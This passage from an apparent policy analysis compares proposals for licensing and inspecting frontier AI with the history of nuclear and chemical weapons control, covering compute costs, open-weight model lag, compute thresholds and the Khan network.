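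Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it could be enforced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He adds that developers who promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, called for a law against AI that is too powerful for people to control.

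*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper, would give the government a larger role. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to draw up a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The Department of Energy already sorts nuclear facilities this way, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set similar levels for work with dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models. For military and intelligence AI, companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face penalties and civil liability.

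WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July. That same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Compulsory? | Who could stop a model | Liability |
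|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025 | Licensed private bodies | No | Nobody directly | Protection from suits over customers' misuse |
| Frontier Act, July 2026 | Licensed independent organisations | Yes | The commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Civil or criminal penalties for disobeying |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry-funded body under government oversight | Later, if the tests prove effective | The body, by failing the model | – |
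| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside the company | Yes | The government | Existing liability stays, even for companies that obey the rules |
| *A Safety and Security Framework*, 2026 | Federal examiners inside the company | Yes | Not specified | Penalties for hiding risks in military AI |

Ball and Amodei disagree most sharply about liability. Ball would protect developers from lawsuits if they accept inspection, while Amodei would make inspection compulsory and offer no such protection in return. Ball's approach would probably meet less resistance because it is voluntary, but Amodei's would also cover developers that don't want to be inspected.

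None of this is likely to become federal law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), expects that an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, have a better chance.

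### Capture by the companies or by the government

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is that large developers want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals partly address this by exempting smaller companies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, they would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

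Inspectors who depend on the industry for money and staff are a more serious problem. INPO can tolerate this dependence because the NRC oversees the same plants. Ball suggests that inspectors sell their shares in AI companies and that the law limit how many come from the industry. Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی* describes a bill that would let developers pay independent assessors if the fee did not depend on the result.

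Officials can also abuse a licensing power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the Commerce order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with the model. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that the government was not targeting Anthropic alone, but without published criteria the company could not prove whether it had been singled out. The bill that Mehr News describes would address this by requiring the Commerce Department to get a judge's approval to stop a model, which it could seek only over an imminent, foreseeable danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. That would have made the June order much harder to justify, though waiting for a judge could be dangerous in an emergency.

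### Regulators who know less than the companies

Ball complained in June that nobody he knew in the administration had experience building frontier AI. Officials had hired someone with that background to run the government's AI testing centre but dismissed him within days. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* likewise found that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. The Fable 5 episode shows why this lack of expertise matters. If officials had tried the jailbreak on other models before 12 June, they would have learned what Anthropic later spent two weeks proving to them.

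Supporters of regulation reply that the state can hire the expertise it lacks. Trahan, who co-sponsored the Frontier Act, says the federal government can't verify every model and shouldn't try. She wants it to accredit private organisations that would work inside the companies and call in officials when something is wrong. INPO similarly borrowed engineers from other plants.

The law can also put the burden of proof on the developer. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary demand evidence that a developer is taking reasonable care. Officials would then evaluate the developer's evidence instead of designing the tests themselves, which is easier but still takes skill and may become harder over time. Nat Purser, of an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that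 more powerful models are more difficult to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

### Free speech and software

The First Amendment may limit what a US licensing law can cover. It clearly protects research papers, so a law that classified AI research as secret, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear research, might require censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. It is unclear whether the amendment also protects the development of AI software, although some judges in the 1990s treated the source code of encryption programs as speech.

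A licence to sell access to a model is easier to defend, because the law would regulate a commercial service and leave everyone free to publish ideas about how to build a model. Inspections of a company's security are even easier to defend. Ball's scheme avoids most of the problem because it is voluntary.

This argument is much harder to apply to open-weight models, because releasing one means publishing a file. A law requiring a licence before release would face its most serious constitutional challenge over these models, and theirs is the only kind of release that regulators cannot reverse.

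## Whether capability is getting cheap for everyone or only behind the leaders

Nuclear governance relied on few actors being able to afford a bomb. In AI, only the newest capabilities are limited to a few actors in this way, because they cost more each year while older ones get cheaper. Licensing would be simpler if only a few companies could ever afford to train a given kind of model, and publishing a model's weights would matter less if anyone could soon afford to train a similar one.

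### Rising costs at the frontier

Developers have increased the compute they use to train leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have risen more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year.

A few cloud companies build most of the large data centres. Barron's (2026) put capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $330 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the Apollo programme cost in present-day dollars. Analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half. Their spending then reached $230.4 billion in one quarter, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. That is about $2.5 billion a day, enough to pay for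 the Manhattan Project every two weeks.

Some of this money also supports general cloud computing and Meta's social networks, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on four of the companies. AI developers rent capacity from the cloud companies, so one data centre may serve several rivals, whereas the Manhattan Project's plants made one product for one customer. A single large data centre is a closer match for a state programme than the companies' total spending. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI expected leading developers to have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, the same range as the Manhattan Project.

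Very few companies can spend this much. Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 was more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Even the leaders may struggle to keep increasing their spending. PYMNTS Intelligence found that the five cloud companies spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large spender to announce a cut within six months. So far the plans have barely changed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that four of the companies still intended to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. If spending did level off, the frontier would probably advance more slowly while older capabilities kept getting cheaper, and smaller developers would be closer behind the leaders.

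### Falling prices for a known capability

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the price of using AI of a given quality falls. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole standard test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. The prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, come from archived copies of a price-comparison website. The tests cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair.

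For each test they fitted the equation

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

where performance is the model's score, rescaled so that gains near 100 per cent count for more. The number c then gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a customer would have little reason to buy it.

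Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science test and 11.7 on the mathematics test, which they summarise as 5 to 10. These estimates are rough. The 90 per cent range for science runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the software test had too few data points to be sure that the cost fell at all. On the science test, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest band. A dangerous ability that first appears in the best models may therefore become cheap faster than the average suggests.

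Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI had earlier published estimates of 10 to 1,000, based on prices per token, but now prefers the lower range. Newer models often use many more tokens to reason through a problem, which cancels part of the saving from lower token prices. In the paper's example, scoring about 27 per cent on a hard mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

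Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better methods, after allowing for cheaper chips and stronger competition. To separate out competition, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. On the mathematics test, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 4.7 a year for open-weight models and 11.7 for all models. Part of the larger fall probably came from companies cutting their profit margins, which they can't do indefinitely.

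Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because leading models became larger and produced longer reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles. If this trend continues, few customers may be able to afford full use of a company's newest model, even if the company offers it to everyone.

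### The dispute over training efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of using a model, but legal thresholds depend on the compute needed to train one. Estimates of how fast that requirement is falling differ widely. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of text. The pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Estimates that also count later stages of training range from about 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

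The high estimates measure how quickly followers catch up. They compare the compute the first developer used with the least anyone later needed for a similar score. Unlike the first developer, a follower knows that the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the first model's answers.

The result also depends heavily on which models a researcher compares. Epoch AI gives almost the same overall score to xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. It estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴. That is an 86-fold reduction in compute in under seven months, but Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. The reduction is smaller for a pair with firmer estimates. DeepSeek's R1, as updated in May 2025, matched Anthropic's Claude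 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier with about an eighth of the compute. Neither pair gives a reliable yearly rate of reduction, because the developer of the later model may already have had better methods when the earlier one came out.

Regulators need the catch-up rate because they want to know who else could build a model that already exists. But developers can train models to do well on well-known tests, so test scores may exaggerate how fast others are catching up in ability. The calculations below assume a threefold improvement each year, which is cautious.

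### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their advantage. They describe the path from money to performance in two steps:

compute = chip efficiency applied to dollars spent

performance = training efficiency applied to compute

Both kinds of efficiency improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance for every developer, including the one with the most money.

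OpenAI's early models show that matching an existing model can get cheaper while building a leading one gets more expensive. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By 2023 OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, so matching GPT-3 no longer put anyone at the frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a similar pattern more recently, in which closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible and open models then make those tasks much cheaper.

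Leaders lose this advantage where better performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more money can do little better. A dangerous ability could reach a similar ceiling. If a model can already help someone design a working weapon, a defender with a better model may not be able to counteract that help. But in a direct contest, such as trading shares or arguing a case in court, even a small lead can matter a great deal.

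The basic model assumes that each developer's budget stays the same and that everyone has equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and each change favours the leaders, who have increased their spending fastest and now publish few of their methods. Theft and the release of weights instead favour the developers behind them.

### A $100 million training run after three years

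Suppose a developer spends $100 million today on a frontier training run. Training efficiency improves threefold a year, chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, and spending on frontier runs grows 3.5 times a year. After t years,

cost of the original capability = $100 million ÷ (3 × 1.49)ᵗ

cost of a frontier run = $100 million × 3.5ᵗ

| Years later | Cost of the original capability | Cost of a frontier run |
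|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $4.3 billion |

After three years, a small company could pay for the cheaper run, but only a very large company could pay for the frontier run, which costs about 3,800 times as much.

The lower figure of $1.1 million covers only the final training run, so the full cost of entry is well above that. A developer also needs skilled staff, data, and experiments to find out which methods work. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more compute on experiments than on final runs, even though they could learn from the leaders.

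### What happens to a fixed threshold

California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes exactly that much compute today. The table shows how much it would take later if training efficiency improved by a factor of 3 or 16 each year, and how much compute the leading training run would use if that amount grew fivefold each year.

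| Years later | Same ability, 3 times a year | Same ability, 16 times a year | Leading run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

Even at the slower rate, a developer could build the model with a third of the threshold amount after one year, and the law would not apply to it. Soon after the second year, the model would also fall below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

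This has arguably happened already. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is above both thresholds and Kimi K2.5 is below both, yet the two models have almost the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, is also below the European threshold, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The threshold covers more developers as chips improve. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.49 times a year, the price of 10²⁶ operations falls by about 70 per cent in three years. Legislators would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep covering models of the same ability, or multiply it by five to keep covering only the leaders. After three years, one threshold would be more than 3,000 times the other.

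The effectiveness of chip controls depends heavily on how fast algorithms become more efficient, which is disputed. At 40 per cent of capacity, about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same capability would take about 1,100 chips, which inspectors might still find. If it grew 16-fold every year, the same capability would take seven chips, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Such rapid improvement may not last three years, but the possibility that it might strengthens the case for the treaty's ban on some research into better algorithms.

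### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can measure the diffusion lag without knowing anyone's budget by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. When it applied a stricter test, requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

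*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In attacks on simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

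The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking and was level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. But a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 per cent, although Mythos Preview was only two months older. By October GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

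| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The real lag may be longer, because open-weight models do better on tests that their developers can see. *How far behind are open models* used 17 tests and recorded when the first closed and first open models passed each score. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Some developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not. But researchers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured service could make those models look worse than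 they are.

Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Researchers usually start counting when a closed model comes out, but its developer may have had the ability for months by then. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August, the measured lag is four months, but the true lag is seven. The extra three months help defenders only if the company lets them use the model during that time, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

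All these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed, so a regulator cannot use them to predict how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading developer introduces a new kind of model and narrowing once others work out how to copy it. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

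A published model may still need expensive machines to run, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

### What distillation adds

Distillation, as the term is now loosely used, means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer can pay for access to a rival's model and collect its answers to train on. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

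In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. Distillation doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

But a very small model cannot learn everything a larger one can do. R1 scored 80 per cent on a mathematics test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the standard tests. A developer that wants strong reasoning in many fields still has to do a lot of its own training by trial and error.

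Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and a rough calculation supports this. If the leaders use five times more compute each year and use it three times more efficiently, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of their compute and equally good methods would then be behind by

lag = log 10 ÷ log 15 = 0.85 years

or about ten months. This is close to the lag on private tests. The shorter lag on public tests might come from distillation, from training on the test questions, or from both.

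Leading developers can make distillation harder by limiting who can use their best models. These limits therefore slow rival developers as well as criminals, at least until another company sells an equally good model.

### What the figures mean for each kind of rule

Licensing and inspection suit the frontier, where the cost of entry keeps rising. A regulator that oversees the biggest spenders will usually see a new danger first. But it has perhaps four to ten months before a similar model can be downloaded, and a licence that binds only the leaders does not cover that model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary review did not yet cover open-weight models. Including them would also have a downside for defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect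 itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

A compute threshold can still help regulators choose which developers to inspect. But a law aimed at a particular ability would have to rely on tests of what a model can do, whatever its training cost, and cover small developers too.

Chip controls delay rivals. On the calculation above, cutting a rival's compute by another factor of ten would put it about ten months further behind, or less if it can distil the leaders' models. The cost of enrichment plants kept nuclear weapons scarce for decades, but a delay of this length would not keep an ability scarce for nearly as long.

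State command has a similar limit. A government that took over the leading developers would control the newest models, but others would match them within about a year. To stay ahead, the government would have to keep paying for frontier development, whose cost more than triples each year.

The lag in hacking capability gives defenders little time to adapt once a fix is public. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender who publishes a fix before distributing it can therefore lose the whole head start on that flaw.

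## Whether nuclear and chemical controls worked on private industry

American law has let private companies run nuclear reactors under licence since 1954, and chemical companies have worked under an international ban on chemical weapons since 1997. Comparing the two industries tests whether control needs a scarce input that outsiders can count. Enriched uranium is such an input, but most ingredients of a chemical weapon are not, because ordinary factories use them to make pesticides, plastics and medicines.

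### How American companies entered nuclear power

Congress ended the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 more because of foreign rivals than because of a need for electricity. Forecasters saw no immediate need for reactors, according to Walker and Wellock, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of a "nuclear power race" in 1953.

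The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave companies access to technical data and let them own reactors under a two-step licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first granted a permit to build if it accepted the company's safety analysis. It granted a second licence, to load fuel and start operating, once the plant was complete and met the safety requirements. This process let construction begin while some safety questions were still open. The AEC judged each application separately because reactor designs varied too much for common standards.

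Companies were cautious at first, because reactors cost more than coal plants and quick profits were unlikely. The Atomic Energy Commission offered to do research in its own laboratories, subsidize companies' research, and let companies use government-owned fuel free for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, two of them without government help.

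The Act also told the AEC to promote the industry it regulated. In January 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design engineers understood much less well than the usual kind, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts reported that nobody had enough information to be sure it could run there safely. The AEC's chairman had meanwhile told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, and they refused to show the governor of Michigan the experts' report.

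Congress responded in 1957 by making such reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. The Detroit reactor went ahead, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though little radioactivity escaped. Congress waited until 1974 to move regulation from the AEC to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has a milder form of the AEC's conflict of interest because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

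Insurance was a bigger obstacle than licensing. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other American industry, but a serious accident could cost much more. General Electric told Congress that without a government scheme it would stop work on a reactor it was building in Illinois. New York's electricity company said it would finish its plant at Indian Point but not load the fuel.

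The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers, and limited the industry's liability for one accident to the total. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a fixed sum so that the industry would not get a "blank check", but nobody could reliably estimate the likely damage, so he chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after an accident at any plant. The pool would now provide roughly $16 billion. This arrangement gives each company a financial interest in how its competitors run their reactors, and the peer inspections introduced after Three Mile Island reinforced that interest.

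The Act was partly a subsidy, since companies did not have to pay for the worst accidents they might cause. But it also guaranteed that money would be available to compensate victims of smaller accidents. AI developers have neither a liability cap nor a duty to insure. Ball's plan for licensed private inspectors would protect developers from some lawsuits but would not create a fund for the people who could no longer sue.

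### What stayed with the state

At first companies could own a reactor but not its fuel, which they leased from the government. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which President Johnson signed in August 1964, let them own enriched uranium. After a transition ending in mid-1973, the owners of power reactors had to buy their fuel. From 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission also enriched uranium for private customers at home and abroad, for a fee.

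The US government kept control of nuclear fuel after it let companies own it. A company needed a licence to hold the fuel, had to guard and account for it, and could not export it without permission. The government also kept the weapons and, for decades, all the enrichment plants. Power companies bought uranium enriched to a few per cent, which is no use in a bomb, and had no commercial reason to want it more highly enriched. The government could therefore open the industry to private owners while keeping enrichment, the step that could turn their fuel into bomb material.

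An AI developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights has a similar arrangement with its customers, except that a company holds the sensitive part instead of the state.

In 1998 the government gave up its enrichment business too. By then, rules on licensing, material accounting and exports had worked on private reactor owners for decades, and the same rules applied to private enrichers. Today a subsidiary of Urenco, a European company, does nearly all commercial enrichment in the United States at a plant in New Mexico. Material within the United States stayed under control after each transfer to private hands. The worst failure of control began in the Netherlands and involved designs rather than material.

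### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering company in 1972. The company was a subcontractor in the uranium enrichment programme that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany ran through Urenco. The programme used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose design was secret. Khan's employer had him translate design documents, and he learned which companies supplied the parts. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with the designs and the list of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

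The list may have been as useful as the designs. Pakistan bought parts and machine tools from European companies, often legally, because export rules then covered complete centrifuges better than components. Even with this help, Pakistan took most of a decade to enrich uranium to the level needed for a bomb.

From the late 1980s, Khan also sold what he knew. His customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya, and many of his partners were private businessmen in Dubai, Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and elsewhere. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for the network and later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and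 the president pardoned him almost immediately. How much Pakistan's military leaders knew is still disputed.

IAEA accounting could not have caught the A.Q. Khan network's trade, because inspectors were checking stocks of uranium while the network sold drawings and machine parts. Relying on states to control companies in their territory also failed. Malaysia had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010.

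However, every customer of Khan's network was a government. No private group is known to have come close to enriching its own uranium, even though designs and parts were for sale. The network made the bomb cheaper for states that were already determined to have one, but the need for a large plant and a supply of uranium still prevented everyone else from building one.

### How governments repaired the rules

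The IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997 was already a partial remedy for the problem of private suppliers, as well as for secret state programmes like Iraq's. Besides accounting for its uranium, a state that accepts the protocol must declare where companies on its territory make centrifuge parts, what listed equipment they export, and what enrichment research they do, even if the research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually demand access at 24 hours' notice. But a state can decline to join, and Iran, Khan's first foreign customer, stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

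The United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard and account for the relevant materials and control their export. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, the resolution binds all UN members, including those that had stayed outside the nuclear treaties.

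A committee of the Council collects reports on what each state has done. It has no inspectors and cannot punish a state that does nothing. Many governments have been slow to pass the laws.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation that is not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A licensed company is therefore outside the main prohibition, although its government must still control its exports and security. The same definition would work poorly for AI because it would cover a criminal group that trained a model for cyberattacks, but not a law-abiding company that published an equally capable model for anyone to download, including the criminals. A resolution on AI would have to specify what governments may allow their lawful companies to release.

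### Laser enrichment in Kentucky

On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed Global Laser Enrichment to enrich uranium with lasers on a commercial scale. The company plans to spend $1.76 billion on a plant near Paducah, Kentucky, and to begin production by 2030, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). The company will start with 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium left by a closed government plant next door, enough for 30 to 40 years of work. A second private company, General Matter, has applied to build a $1.5 billion enrichment plant on the government site.

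In 1946 the AEC would have owned such a plant. Now Silex Systems of Australia, which invented the process, owns 51 per cent of Global Laser Enrichment, and Cameco of Canada owns 49 per cent. According to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*, the company received a licence in 2012 for a plant in North Carolina and gave it up in 2021 without having built anything. The main reason was low uranium prices. The new plant may not be built either. Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* notes that the owners have not yet made a final decision to invest.

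The licence caps enrichment at 8 per cent, far below bomb grade. In 2001 the Department of Energy also classified parts of the process as restricted data, although private researchers had developed it, because the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules cover nuclear information no matter who produces it. American officials have no comparable power over a new method of training AI.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, explains why laser enrichment plants worry specialists. It cites a 2016 estimate that a plant able to supply one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court, while commercial centrifuge plants often cover tens of thousands of square metres. Satellites would have trouble finding a building that small, and it would also use less electricity. Suspicious laser orders would be harder to recognise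 because hospitals and factories buy many of the same kinds.

The IAEA developed its methods for finding secret enrichment plants mainly for centrifuges, and *SILEX*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends new detection methods and tighter export rules for laser enrichment. It describes the technology as beyond terrorist groups and treats states with advanced industries as the greater concern. A laser plant needs the same uranium compound as a centrifuge plant, so inspectors can still follow the material to some extent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative agrees that a secret programme would remain difficult.

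Laser enrichment weakens control of enrichment plants much more than control of uranium, because better lasers do not change the amount of uranium in a bomb. Better AI methods do reduce the number of chips that a given model needs, so chips are losing value as a controllable input.

The licensing process also leaves out part of the proliferation risk. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to assess that risk before licensing a new enrichment technology. The NRC refused in 2013, saying its existing rules were enough. Those rules cover whether a company can keep its own plant and secrets safe, but not whether a commercial success in Kentucky would encourage other countries to try the same method. A regulator that tests AI models one at a time could easily overlook the same risk, since a company that succeeds also shows its competitors which methods are worth trying.

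The NRC followed a process that applicants and neighbours could see. It announced in March that people could request a hearing (NRC, 2026), and it published its safety and environmental reports before deciding. Local opponents sued over the environmental review, but the case was dropped or dismissed before the NRC issued the licence. The review took almost 16 months after the NRC accepted the application, and finished two months early. By contrast, the Trump administration decided on its AI restrictions in June within weeks, without published criteria. But if an AI model had to wait 16 months for a decision, freely available models would probably catch up with it before then.

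### A chemical weapons ban that industry helped to write

During the 1980s, Western companies sold Iraq and Libya chemicals and equipment that both countries used to make poison gas. In 1990 a West German court jailed the head of one of these companies, Imhausen-Chemie, for helping to build Libya's plant at Rabta. Chemical manufacturers wanted to separate themselves from this trade. They also had a practical reason to take part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, since inspectors would be coming into their plants.

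Chemical industry representatives met government officials in Canberra in 1989 and advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. Governments signed the treaty in 1993, and it came into force in 1997. When the US Senate hesitated to ratify it, the main association of American chemical companies campaigned for ratification. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

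The treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes, keeps or uses it to harm people through its toxicity, unless the purpose is one the treaty allows, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons. This covers substances the negotiators had never heard of. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists had once studied as a painkiller. In response, the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, said that the ban covers any such use, whether the toxin came from a frog or a laboratory.

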